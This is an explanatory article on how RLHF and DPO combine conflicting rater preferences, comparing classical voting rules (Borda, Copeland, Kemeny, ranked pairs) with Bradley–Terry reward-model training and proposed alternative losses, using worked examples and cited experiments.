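# Choosing a voting rule to combine preference rankings in AI training

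## What is being combined, and what do the main voting rules do?

A language model first learns to predict text. People or other models then compare several of its responses to the same prompt and indicate which they prefer, and developers use these judgements to adjust the model. The best-known procedure of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The judges often disagree, but training has to produce one model, so some step in the process determines whose preference prevails. Social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, calls such a step a voting rule. *Differential Voting* (2026) treats RLHF as an election in which the rule for counting votes is the loss function, the quantity that training minimises.

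The voters here are *raters*, the people or models that rank or compare responses. The candidates are the *responses*, the model outputs being compared.

### From comparisons to a trained model

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard pipeline. A rater sees a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. When raters rank more than two responses, developers often split each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of four responses becomes six comparisons. Developers then pool the comparisons from all raters, recording each as a prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one.

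The developer next fits a *reward model*, a model that gives every response a numerical score *r*. Most pipelines assume the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the chance that one response wins a comparison depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73% and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Fitting means finding the scores that make the pooled comparisons most probable. To do this, the developer minimises the sum of log(1 + exp(−(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)))) over all comparisons, where y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one.

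The last step trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the ideal case, the new probability of a response is its old probability times exp(β·r), rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. Here r is the response's score, and β sets how strongly scores affect the probabilities. At β = 10, a score gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds between two responses by about 2.7; at β = 50, the same gap multiplies them by about 148. Halpern and colleagues therefore warn that aggregation errors that look minor in the scores can become large in the trained model. Some developers instead use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the language model to the same conflicting comparisons without a separate reward model.

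That pool can include comparisons from raters who disagree. Suppose five raters compare two responses, and three prefer the first. The best-fitting score gap is log(3/2), about 0.41, because σ(0.41) is 0.6. The gap would be the same if all five raters held the same view and each made the same error 40% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model assumes this second case, treating raters as interchangeable and their disagreement as noise around a shared truth. If three raters firmly hold one view and two firmly hold the opposite, the fit still produces a single score gap, which resolves their dispute in roughly the way the Borda count (defined below) would.

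### Differences from an election

*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) compares elections with preference training. An election has a short, fixed list of candidates. Theorists usually assume that every voter ranks all of them, and the result is one or a few winners. In preference training, the options are the endless possible pairs of a prompt and a response. Each rater sees only a tiny fraction of them, few raters see any given response, and nothing guarantees which raters judge which responses. The raters may also be unlike the people who will use the model. The developer wants to use their judgments to score responses that nobody has judged, which Dai and Fleisig compare to rating any new candidate as well as the current ones.

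The outcome is also different, because a trained model gives each response some probability instead of producing a single winner. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes the model as a probabilistic voting rule, which turns raters' preferences into a distribution over responses. A reward model with good voting properties is not enough, because users interact only with the final model. Halpern and colleagues point out that the final model may not share the reward model's properties.

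Applying voting theory to AI training changes even its definitions. Dai and Fleisig adapt Condorcet consistency (explained shortly) to scores by replacing the count of raters on each side with an average of their differences in reward. This average can favour a response that only a minority prefers, if the minority feels strongly enough. The classical definitions, which assume a short list of options and complete rankings, are worth learning first.

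### The rules on one profile

Maura-Rivero and colleagues use a small example. Five raters rank three colours:

- two raters rank red first, then green, then blue;
- three raters rank blue first, then red, then green.

The full collection of rankings is called a *profile*. For any two responses, the *majority margin* is the number of raters who prefer one minus the number who prefer the other. Blue beats both red and green by 3 to 2, a margin of 1 in each case, and red beats green by 5 to 0, a margin of 5. A *Condorcet winner*, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician, is a response that a majority prefers to each of the others in one-on-one comparisons. Blue is the Condorcet winner here.

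Some profiles have no Condorcet winner. For example, one rater might rank red > blue > green, another green > red > blue, and a third blue > green > red. Red then beats blue, blue beats green, and green beats red, each by 2 to 1. This is a *Condorcet cycle*, and it can occur even when every rater is consistent.

Cycles can occur only with three or more responses, which is also when the natural extensions of majority voting can choose different winners. With two responses and an odd number of raters, simple majority is the only rule that always produces one winner, treats raters alike, treats responses alike and never makes a winner lose because it gained support. Kenneth May proved this in 1952, and Grossi (2021) gives the argument in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*.

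*Plurality* selects the response with the most first places. Blue has three, red two and green none, so blue wins. Plurality ignores everything below the top of each ranking, so it can reject an option that most voters prefer to the winner. In Grossi's version of a Roman Senate vote on the freedmen of a dead consul, 102 senators preferred acquittal, then banishment, then death; 101 preferred banishment, then acquittal, then death; and 100 preferred death, then banishment, then acquittal. Under plurality, acquittal wins with about a third of the votes, although senators preferred banishment to acquittal by 201 to 102 and to death by 203 to 100.

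*Instant-runoff voting* repeatedly removes the response with the fewest first places and transfers the votes of raters who ranked it first to their next remaining choice. In the colour profile, green is eliminated first, and blue then beats red, 3 to 2. Banishment would have won in the Senate under this rule. But the rule can eliminate a response that beats every other one head to head. If two raters instead rank red, green, blue, two rank blue, green, red, and one ranks green, red, blue, then green beats each rival by 3 to 2. Green still has the fewest first places, so it is eliminated first, and red wins.

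The *Borda count* gives a response one point for each response a rater ranks below it, then adds the points across raters. In the original profile, red gets 2 points from each of two raters and 1 from each of three, for a total of 7. Blue gets 2 from each of three raters, for a total of 6, and green gets 2 in total. Blue is the Condorcet winner because three of the five raters put it first, but red wins the Borda count because no rater places it last and two place blue last. Borda can also select the Condorcet winner, as it does in the altered profile of the last paragraph, where green wins with 6 points to red's 5 and blue's 4.

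The remaining rules start from the head-to-head majorities. The *Copeland rule* ranks responses by how many others they beat, regardless of the margin. Blue beats two, red one, and green none, so blue wins. *Maximin* selects the response with the most support in its worst contest. Blue has at least three raters behind it in every contest, red has only two against blue, and green has none against red, so blue wins again.

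The *Kemeny rule* finds the complete ranking with the fewest disagreements with the raters, counting one for each pair that a rater orders the other way, and selects the response at its top. The ranking blue, red, green produces 4 disagreements, all from the two raters who put red first. Red, blue, green produces 5; red, green, blue produces 6; and the other three rankings produce more. As a second justification for the rule, Grossi proves that if a true ranking exists and each rater judges each pair correctly with the same probability above one half, independently every time, then the Kemeny ranking is the most likely to be the true one. Kemeny and Bradley–Terry fitting both treat raters as noisy instruments, but they assume different kinds of noise, so they can select different winners.

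*Ranked pairs* sorts the majorities from the largest margin to the smallest and locks them in one by one, skipping any that would complete a cycle. It locks in red over green first, then blue's two narrow victories, so blue wins. The *Schulze method* compares responses through chains of majorities, where a chain is as strong as its weakest majority. A response wins if its strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as the rival's strongest chain back. No chain leads from red or green to blue, so blue wins again.

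A rule that selects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one is *Condorcet-consistent*. Copeland, maximin, Kemeny, ranked pairs and Schulze all qualify, so they can disagree about the winner only when no Condorcet winner exists. A profile of sixty voters that Grossi takes from the economist H. Peyton Young has no Condorcet winner. In it, 23 voters rank the three options XYZ, 17 YZX, 10 ZXY, 8 ZYX and 2 YXZ. X beats Y by 33 to 27, Y beats Z by 42 to 18, and Z beats X by 35 to 25.

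| Rule | Five-rater colour profile | Sixty-voter cycle | Condorcet-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | blue | X | no |
| Instant-runoff | blue | X | no |
| Borda | red | Y | no |
| Copeland | blue | three-way tie | yes |
| Maximin | blue | Y | yes |
| Kemeny | blue | Y | yes |
| Ranked pairs | blue | Y | yes |
| Schulze | blue | Y | yes |

The last four rules break the cycle at its narrowest majority, X over Y. Ties aside, they always agree in this way when there are three responses, but they can differ when there are four or more.

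### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow approached the matter from the other end around 1950. He wrote down conditions that a good rule might have to meet and asked which rules meet them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *Arrow's Theorem*, lists five:

- the result is always an ordering of the options, never a cycle;
- the rule can handle any individual rankings at all;
- if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the result;
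- no single person's preferences always prevail;
- the result's comparison of two options depends only on how individuals compare those two.

The last condition goes by the name *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Arrow proved that with three or more options no rule meets all five.

Grossi's proof uses decisive groups. A group of raters is decisive if, whenever all its members prefer one response to another, the combined ranking also places that response higher. The unanimity condition makes the group of all raters decisive. Grossi shows that, given the other conditions, the overlap of any two decisive groups is decisive, and that however the raters are split in two, exactly one side is decisive. If the number of raters is finite, taking overlaps repeatedly leads to a decisive group with a single rater, who is a dictator.

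Every rule in the table violates independence. Each can produce a full ranking if we select a winner, set it aside and apply the rule again to the remaining options. All eight rules then meet Arrow's other four conditions, so by his theorem they must fail independence. In the colour profile, if the two red-first raters move green from second place to last, the Borda winner changes from red to blue, now 8 points to 7, even though no rater has changed their ranking of red against blue. In the Senate example, moving death to the bottom of every ballot changes the plurality winner from acquittal to banishment. In the altered profile where instant-runoff voting failed, moving blue to the bottom of every ranking changes the winner from red to green. The Condorcet-consistent rules violate independence only when there is a cycle. In the three-rater cycle above, all three colours tie, but red wins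 outright if every rater moves green to the bottom. Pairwise majority on its own satisfies independence, but it can return a cycle instead of an ordering.

How much this matters is debatable. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, restates the theorem for raters and model outputs, and concludes that no unique voting rule lets developers train a model while respecting democratic norms. That is fair about uniqueness, but it doesn't make the rules equally bad, and a developer can still decide which condition matters least. Maskin, in *A Resolution of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, argues that independence is too strict because it stops a rule from responding to how strongly voters feel. Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* states a weaker condition along these lines, which also lets the comparison of two options depend on how many others each voter ranks between them. Borda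 meets this condition. On this view, the switch from red to blue was legitimate because green was no longer between them.

The defence is weaker for language models than for elections. In an election, a gap of several places between two candidates may well reflect how strongly a voter prefers one to the other. When people rank a model's responses, the size of the gap also depends on which responses the developer happened to sample, and Halpern and colleagues note that samples often contain many paraphrases of one answer.

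### Two separate demands

A developer choosing a voting rule may want it to select the Condorcet winner whenever one exists and to resist raters who misreport their preferences. A rule is *strategyproof* if no rater can gain by misreporting. Dai and Fleisig think this property is less pressing in preference training because there are so many options and the outcome is a score. They may be right that the problem is smaller there, but all of a reward model's scores depend on the same parameters, so a dishonest comparison can also shift the scores of responses the rater never saw.

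Meeting one demand does not bring the other with it. Let one fixed rater decide everything, and the rule is strategyproof: the rater in charge has no reason to lie and the others have no influence. If that rater is one of the two who put red first, the rule selects red, and blue's majorities count for nothing. (The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows how little room there is to do better once three or more responses can win.)

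Condorcet consistency does not prevent raters from gaining by misreporting their rankings. Suppose that, of seven raters, three truly rank red, blue, green; two rank blue, red, green; and two rank green, blue, red. Blue is the Condorcet winner, beating red by 4 to 3 and green by 5 to 2. Now suppose the first three raters submit red, green, blue instead, a tactic known as *burying*. In the submitted rankings, green beats blue by 5 to 2, red beats green by 5 to 2, and blue still beats red by 4 to 3. Maximin, Kemeny, ranked pairs and Schulze all resolve this cycle in favour of red, the first choice of the three raters who misreported. All four rules are still Condorcet consistent, because the guarantee applies to the rankings that raters submit, and blue is not the Condorcet winner in those rankings.

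## Which voting rule does ordinary reward-model training apply?

Developers fit a reward model by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss, without programming in Borda, Copeland or any other voting rule. Under a few specific conditions, the resulting scores rank the responses by Borda count, so ordinary training can fail to rank a Condorcet winner first.

### Predicted wins equal observed wins

Take a single prompt. For two responses y and z, let n(y, z) be the number of times raters compare them, and let p(y, z) be the fraction of those comparisons that y wins. The Bradley–Terry loss is then

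L(r) = −Σ n(y, z) · [p(y, z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z)) + p(z, y) · log σ(r(z) − r(y))],

with one term for each pair. At the minimum, the slope of the loss with respect to every score is zero. For the score of y, this means

Σ n(y, z) · σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ n(y, z) · p(y, z),

where both sums run over the other responses z. The right side is the number of comparisons that y won, and the left side is the number that the fitted model predicts it would win. If the prediction were too low, raising y's score would reduce the loss, so the fit would not yet be at its minimum.

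Only the totals have to match, so the model can overstate y's chances against one rival if it understates them by the same total amount against others.

Now suppose that each of N raters ranks all the responses and the developer splits every ranking into pairs. Every pair then appears N times, and the number of comparisons that y won is its Borda count. Divide both sides by N and add ½, which is the chance σ(0) that the formula gives a response against itself:

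F(r(y)) = Borda(y)/N + ½, where F(t) = Σ σ(t − r(z)) over all responses z, including y.

The function F is the same for every response, and it increases with t because each of its terms does, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. Halpern and colleagues give essentially this proof.

The loss also shows how little of the profile affects the fit. Since log σ(r(y) − r(z)) equals r(y) − log(exp r(y) + exp r(z)), the loss simplifies to

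L(r) = N · Σ log(exp r(y) + exp r(z)) − Σ Borda(y) · r(y),

where the first sum runs over pairs and the second over responses. The raters' judgements appear only in the Borda counts. Two profiles with the same Borda counts and the same number of raters therefore produce identical scores, even if different responses win the head-to-head contests.

### The fit on the colour profile

In the colour profile, two raters rank red > green > blue and three rank blue > red > green. The Borda counts are 7 for red, 6 for blue and 2 for green, so with five raters, the predicted wins per rater must add up to 1.4 for red, 1.2 for blue and 0.4 for green. Only differences between scores matter, so we can fix blue's score at 0, which gives red a score of about 0.31 and green about −1.24.

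A second profile has the same Borda counts. Two raters rank red, blue, green; two rank blue, red, green; and one ranks green, red, blue. Red is the Condorcet winner this time, but the fitted scores are the same.

| Contest | Raters in the colour profile | Raters in the second profile | Fitted model for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red over blue | 40% | 60% | 58% |
| Red over green | 100% | 80% | 82% |
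| Blue over green | 60% | 80% | 78% |

The model fits the second group quite well. For the colour profile, it predicts the wrong winner in the most important contest. It has red beating blue 58% of the time, when only 40% of the raters prefer red.

This is still the best available fit, because red's single score also has to account for its 5–0 win over green. If the developer forced red and blue to have equal scores, the loss per rater would fall by about 0.04 on the red–blue contest but rise by about 0.06 on the two contests with green.

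The Condorcet and Borda winners cannot differ if the Bradley–Terry model is correct. If one set of scores generated all the comparisons, the top-scoring response would beat every other response more than half the time, so it would win under both rules. The winners can differ only when no single set of scores reproduces the exact share of raters who prefer each response in every pair, as in the colour profile.

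Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the prediction on Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google, which they asked to name its favourite colour. To imitate human feedback, they generated 2,048 comparisons, drawing two colours and one member of the population at random for each. They fitted a reward model to these comparisons and then trained the language model with reinforcement learning, without a penalty for moving away from the starting model. After training, the language model answered red with probability close to 1.

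With green left out, the same procedure led to blue. The Borda winner and the majority winner are the same when there are only two responses, so this also fits the theorem. On a three-way Condorcet cycle, training settled on a single colour, which was green in the reported run. All three Borda counts are equal in that cycle, so chance variation in sampling and training decides which colour wins.

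### Hidden context

The mathematics is much older than language models. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation between predicted and observed wins to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, and note that Bradley and Terry later found it independently. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) restated the Borda result for RLHF and generalized it.

*Hidden context* is anything that affects a rater's choice but does not reach the reward model, such as the rater's identity, the criterion they were applying, or a passing error of judgement. The theorem holds for all of these if Borda count is taken to mean the average chance, across hidden contexts, that a response beats the others. One person judging by two criteria can therefore produce the same conflict as two people who disagree. Raters also have an incentive to misreport their preferences, as they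 do under Borda.

The paper's main example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. The information matters a great deal to poorer students. Training on comparisons teaches the chatbot to leave it out, although including it would benefit users more on average.

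Comparisons show which response a rater prefers, but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a response's Borda count is equivalent to its average percentile, which is its position among all the alternatives in each hidden context, averaged over those contexts. A student who urgently needs a piece of information can rank it first, but can't give it extra weight because the need is urgent.

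The Borda winner can be a poor choice even when majority preference and average benefit favor the same response. In the paper's example, 60% of raters value response A at 10 and the rest value it at 0. 90% value response B at 3 and the rest value it at 1, while everyone values C at 2. A has the highest average value, at 6 against 2.8 for B and 2 for C. It is also the Condorcet winner, since 60% of raters prefer it to each rival. But B gets 1.3 wins per rater, 0.4 against A and 0.9 against C, while A gets 1.2, so the reward model scores B highest.

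Siththaranjan and colleagues also identify a case in which the problem disappears. If hidden context acts like random noise, drawn independently from the same distribution for every response, and that distribution meets a mild condition, the fitted scores rank responses by average value. The noise assumption is plausible for careless errors but much less plausible for lasting differences in values, because those affect some responses far more than others.

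#### What the experiments tested

One experiment tested the theorem directly, on artificial data. The alternatives were numbers between 0 and 1. A number below 0.8 was worth its own value, while any higher number was worth either twice its value or nothing, depending on a hidden coin toss. The average value therefore still rises all the way to 1. The Borda count, written as an average percentile, drops at 0.8 from about 0.9 to 0.45, because the higher numbers lose to almost everything when the toss makes them worth nothing. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count, as predicted.

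The second experiment used HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic in which raters judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama 2 7B and tested them on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to get a chatbot to produce harmful content. Each pair contained one safe and one harmful response. The reward model trained only on helpfulness judgements scored the harmful response higher in 52.4% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for the model trained only on harmlessness judgements and 25.1% for the model trained on both.

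One proposed remedy is to have the reward model predict a range of possible scores for each response. A wide range indicates that the judgements in the data conflict. When responses were compared by the bottom 1% of this range, the best version scored the harmful response higher in 13.4% of pairs. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, against 68.2% for ordinary training on the same data. The benefit came from using the bottom of the range. When responses were compared by their average scores instead, the same version scored the harmful response higher in 32.1% of pairs, which was worse than ordinary training.

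The jailbreak results show that mixing two criteria affects a reward model, but not that the model mixes them by Borda count. Many ways of combining the judgements would give a figure between 3.7% and 52.4%, and the paper does not compute Borda counts for these responses.

They also had to alter the data to create the conflict. In the original dataset, most prompts judged for harmlessness were attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, so the prompt indicated which criterion applied. They therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. Training combines conflicting judgements like votes only when nothing in the reward model's input distinguishes them.

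### The starting model and direct preference optimisation

Reward scores favour the Borda winner, but the trained model may still give another response most often. This is because training with the usual penalty only multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(β·r) and rescales. Halpern and colleagues point out that the Borda count then ranks responses by how much their probabilities grow, which may differ from the order of the final probabilities.

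For the colour profile, suppose the starting model gives each colour a probability of one third. At β = 1, training produces red 51% of the time, blue 38% and green 11%. At β = 10, where the penalty is weaker, it produces red 95% of the time and blue 5%. Now suppose the starting model answers blue 90% of the time and red and green 5% each. At β = 5, training still produces blue about 80% of the time, and red overtakes blue only once β exceeds about 9.5. A strong penalty keeps the Condorcet winner, blue, ahead here only because the starting model already favoured it.

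DPO, which skips the separate reward model, reaches the same ideal result. Write π₀(y) for the starting probability of a response and π(y) for its new probability. Rearranging the formula for the trained model gives

r(y) = (1/β) · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + a constant.

DPO replaces the score in the Bradley–Terry loss with this expression. The constant cancels because the loss depends only on score differences. (Papers on DPO usually write β for what is 1/β here.) If the language model can represent any distribution over the responses, and the starting model gives each response some probability, every set of scores corresponds to exactly one trained model. Minimising the loss over models is then the same as minimising it over scores, so the Borda theorem applies to the ratios π(y)/π₀(y).

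The literature describes the relationship between DPO and RLHF in two ways. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) treats them as equivalent in an analysis that considers one prompt at a time and assumes a fully flexible model. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) equates RLHF with Borda only when there is no penalty, and describes DPO as adding one. These descriptions are compatible because DPO matches RLHF at the same β, and neither is certain to select the Borda winner while β is finite.

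DPO treats responses that nobody has compared differently. A separate reward model scores those responses, and reinforcement learning uses the scores, whereas the DPO loss includes only responses in the dataset. If training halves the probability of every compared response and moves the freed probability to uncompared ones, the loss does not change. The Borda ranking still holds among the compared responses, but the loss alone does not determine how often the model will produce any of them.

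### Is RLHF really Borda?

Writers often state the result without its conditions. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, for example, write in their introduction that preference-learning objectives implicitly apply voting rules, "most notably Borda count". For a reward model, the theorem in its simple form requires that:

- training can set each response's score freely, without changing the score of any other response;
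- raters compare every pair equally often, and the loss uses the share of raters on each side;
- training reaches the minimum of the loss, and the scores there are finite.

The trained language model selects the Borda winner only if reinforcement learning also finds the highest-scoring response and there is no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Developers can easily meet the requirement of finite scores by adding a small penalty on the squares of the scores. Without the penalty, if every rater puts green last, the loss keeps falling as green's score goes towards minus infinity, so there is no minimum. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the theorem with this penalty included. It adds a term to F that also increases with the score, so the scores still rank the options by Borda count.

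How developers record disagreement matters more. Halpern and colleagues report that many alignment projects reduce the judgements on each pair to a single majority label before fitting the reward model. In the colour profile, the label for red against blue would record only that blue won, not the 3–2 split. Each response's total then becomes the number of rivals it beats by majority, so the same theorem gives the Copeland ranking, with blue first. Whether a project applies Borda or Copeland can therefore depend on a step that its developers regard as data cleaning.

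The other two requirements rarely hold in practice. If some pairs appear more often than others, a response's win total also depends on which responses it was compared with. And a reward model is a neural network that scores every response with the same parameters, so changing one score changes others. At the minimum of the loss, the slope is zero for each parameter, but a response's predicted wins may still differ from its observed wins.

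Real preference data usually contains only a few comparisons for any one response, and often just one. If scores could be set freely, the loss would keep pushing the score of a response that won its only comparison further above the score of the response it beat. The reward model gives the winning response a moderate score only because it has also learned from other prompts and responses. That score depends on which prompts and responses the network treats as similar, and the theorem does not cover this.

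The direct evidence comes from two experiments in settings close to the theorem's assumptions, one using numbers on a line and the other using three colours. Both agreed with the prediction. They support the claim that Bradley–Terry training tends towards Borda when it has plentiful comparisons of the same few responses, but they do not establish that a commercial chatbot's reward model ranks its responses by Borda count. "RLHF is Borda" is therefore best read as a statement about the training objective.

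Using pairwise comparisons also does not force developers to use Borda. Splitting rankings into pairs does discard some information. Suppose one rater ranks blue, red, green and another ranks green, red, blue. Every pair is tied, and red has no first places. If the rankings were red, blue, green and green, blue, red, every pair would still be tied, but red would have one first place. No method that uses only the pairwise results can distinguish these two cases, so none can reproduce plurality.

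Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, among rules that give a fixed number of points for each place in a ranking, only Borda and rules equivalent to it can be computed from pairwise results alone. Copeland and maximin don't award points by place, but they too need only pairwise results. The comparisons developers already collect are therefore enough to find the Condorcet winner, provided they cover every pair.

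## How can training be made to select the Condorcet winner?

Once raters have compared every pair of responses, a developer can identify the Condorcet winner from the results, if there is one. Training a model to produce that response requires changing the pipeline. The developer can alter the labels before fitting, use a different loss, refit several times while dropping weak responses, or stop giving each response a single score.

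### Majority labels

The smallest change is to hold a vote on each pair before fitting the reward model. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, set out the procedure. For each pair, the developer counts the raters on both sides and keeps one comparison, which records the majority's choice. The loss is the usual one, applied to these labels:

L(r) = −Σ log σ(r(y) − r(z)), with one term for each pair in which a majority prefers y to z.

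As the last section explained, fitting these labels ranks the responses by the Copeland rule, so a Condorcet winner gets the highest score.

In the colour profile, this puts blue first. But blue beats every other colour, so raising its score always reduces the loss, and no finite scores minimise it. This happens whenever there is a Condorcet winner, so the developer needs a penalty on large scores. With a penalty of 0.01 times the sum of the squared scores, blue gets about 2.9, red 0 and green about −2.9. An odd number of labels per pair is also advisable, because the loss drops tied pairs and the Copeland result depends on every pair counting equally.

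Xiao and colleagues prove that the method has other good properties when raters supply complete rankings. If the majority preferences form a single ranking, the scores reproduce it. If every rater prefers one response to another, the preferred one scores higher. To see why, suppose every rater puts red above green. Anyone who puts green above a third response must also put red above it, so red beats every response that green beats. Red also beats green, so it has more wins.

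Majority labels don't record how large each majority was, so red's 5–0 win over green counts the same as blue's 3–2 win over red. Xiao and colleagues also propose a condition called preference matching. If some distribution over responses reproduces the raters' split on every pair, the rule should return that distribution. With two responses and a 3–2 split, the model should produce the more popular one 60% of the time. Converting ordinary Bradley–Terry scores into probabilities meets this condition, but majority labelling cannot, because it treats a 3–2 split like a unanimous vote.

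#### How many labels each pair needs

If the five raters in the colour profile are the only people who matter, five labels per pair are enough. But usually the raters are a sample from a larger population, and the majority in a small sample can differ from the population's majority.

Xiao and colleagues use the one-label-per-pair case to explain why ordinary RLHF works as well as it does. Developers often buy only one label per pair because a second would double the cost of annotation. Every recorded share is then 0 or 1, so majority labelling changes nothing and ordinary training ranks the Condorcet winner first. Xiao and colleagues call this property "largely incidental" because it results from a limit on cost.

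It is also weaker than it sounds, because the theorem concerns the Condorcet winner in the recorded labels. Suppose a large population has the same proportions as the colour profile, and every label comes from a new rater drawn at random. The fitted scores then come out as follows, with percentages rounded:

| Labels per pair | Blue scores highest | Red scores highest | All three tie |
|---|---|---|---|
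| 1 | 36% | 40% | 24% |
| 5 | 47% | 32% | 22% |
| 25 | 72% | 15% | 13% |
| 95 | 95% | 2% | 2% |

With one label per pair, red is more likely than blue to come first. Blue has to beat both red and green, with a 60% chance each time, so it comes first 36% of the time. Red always beats green, so it only has to beat blue, which happens 40% of the time. In the remaining cases the labels form a cycle. If a single rater labels all three pairs instead, blue comes first 60% of the time and red 40%, the same as letting one random person decide.

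Close contests need far more labels. Identifying which of two responses the majority prefers, and being right 19 times in 20, takes about 67 labels when the population splits 60–40 and about 6,800 when it splits 51–49. In OpenAI's published procedure, quoted by Xiao and colleagues, raters ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. Nine responses make 36 pairs, so collecting 95 separate labels for each pair would take 3,420 labels for one prompt. Having each rater rank all nine responses takes much less work, since 95 rankings would provide the same number of labels for every pair.

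Halpern and colleagues report that many projects already take majority votes before fitting, so this method requires no new software. But it requires enough raters per pair to make each majority vote reliable.

### A different loss

*Differential Voting* leaves the conflicting comparisons as they are and replaces the Bradley–Terry loss. Write Δ for the score of the preferred response minus the score of the rejected one. The two proposed losses for a single comparison are:

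- Soft Kemeny: σ(−Δ/τ)
- Soft Copeland: −s(Δ) + (λ/2)·Δ², where s(Δ) = tanh[k·(σ(Δ/τ) − ½)]

The developer chooses the positive numbers τ, k and λ.

Soft Kemeny is close to 0 when the scores clearly agree with the rater and close to 1 when they clearly disagree, so its total approximates the number of disagreements, which the Kemeny rule minimises. The paper proves that as τ shrinks towards zero, the minimum approaches a Kemeny ranking, or the best ranking the reward model can represent. In the colour profile, that ranking puts blue first.

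Soft Kemeny is harder to train with, though. The Bradley–Terry loss corrects badly misordered pairs most strongly, while Soft Kemeny hardly corrects them because its loss is nearly flat when the two scores are far apart. With τ = 1 and the wrong response ahead by 5, the correction is about 150 times weaker than under Bradley–Terry. A reward model that starts with the wrong order could therefore keep it.

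#### What Soft Copeland computes

The function s levels off, so once a response is clearly ahead, a larger lead adds almost nothing. This is meant to imitate Copeland's rule, which counts wins and ignores margins. The λ term keeps the scores finite.

The paper proves that, for a single pair, the score gap that minimises this loss favours the side with the majority. It also proves that, if the scores are held fixed, the sum of soft wins approaches the count of actual wins as s approaches a step function. Neither result covers training, which adjusts the scores to minimise the loss over all pairs together.

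That minimum is easy to work out in the extreme cases. Let m be the majority margin of y over z, divided by the number of raters, and let Δ now be y's score minus z's. Averaged over the raters, the loss on this pair is

−m · s(Δ) + (λ/2) · Δ².

This loss still weights each comparison by its full margin, so red's 5–0 win over green (m = 1) counts five times as much as each of blue's 3–2 wins (m = 0.2). If λ is very small and s is close to a step, the total is smallest for the ranking with the fewest disagreements, so the loss gives the Kemeny ranking. If λ is large, the scores stay near zero, where s is almost a straight line. Each response's score is then proportional to the sum of its margins, which gives the Borda ranking again. For the colour profile, those sums are 0.8 for red, 0.4 for blue and −1.2 for green.

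Soft Copeland can select blue or red on the same data, depending on λ. With a weak penalty it favours the Condorcet winner, but only because it then follows the Kemeny rule rather than Copeland. To get the Copeland ranking, a developer would have to combine the loss with majority labels.

#### Properties and experiments

The paper lists which voting properties each loss has:

| Loss | Intended rule | Respects unanimity | Selects a majority's first choice | Selects the Condorcet winner | Independence |
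|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, exponential, hinge | Borda-like | yes | no | no | no |
| Soft Copeland | Copeland | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Soft Kemeny | Kemeny | yes | no (an error) | yes | no |

The marked entry must be wrong, because a response that more than half the raters rank first beats every other response by majority, so any rule that always selects the Condorcet winner must select it. The entries for the two new losses describe the voting rules that the losses approximate, so they apply only when the settings bring each loss close to its rule.

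The experiments used five, seven or nine alternatives and no language model. The reward model was a list of numbers, one per alternative. Comparisons came from four kinds of artificial population: clear utilities, sharply separated utilities, near-ties and Condorcet cycles. Soft Kemeny came consistently closer to the Kemeny ranking than Bradley–Terry did. Soft Copeland found the Copeland winner when the majorities were stable but became unreliable near ties.

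A second experiment mixed several hidden contexts, each with its own utilities. Bradley–Terry often missed the Condorcet winner. Soft Kemeny always selected it, and Soft Copeland did so when its lead was stable.

Bradley–Terry reportedly stayed far from the Kemeny ranking even in the populations with clear utilities. This is puzzling because the Borda and Kemeny rankings normally coincide when one utility per alternative determines every comparison, so Bradley–Terry should have found both. Sampling or optimisation may explain part of the reported gap. The experiments show that the choice of loss can change the winner, but they are weak evidence for using these losses on a real reward model.

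### Repeated Borda

The Borda count goes wrong on the colour profile because red collects easy points from green. The obvious repair is to remove green and count again. Three old rules fix Borda, two of them in this way:

- *Black's rule* selects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise.
- *Baldwin's rule* removes the response with the lowest Borda count, recounts among the rest, and repeats.
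- *Nanson's rule* removes every response whose Borda count is at or below the average, recounts, and repeats.

Baldwin and Nanson end in a tie if all the remaining responses have the same count. On the colour profile, only green is below the average count of 5, so both rules remove it. Blue then leads red by 3 to 2 and wins.

Blue survived the first round because it is the Condorcet winner, and a Condorcet winner always scores above average. The average share of comparisons won across all the responses is exactly half, because every comparison has one winner and one loser. A Condorcet winner wins more than half of its comparisons against each rival, so it wins more than half overall. It is still the Condorcet winner after other responses are removed, so it survives every later round too.

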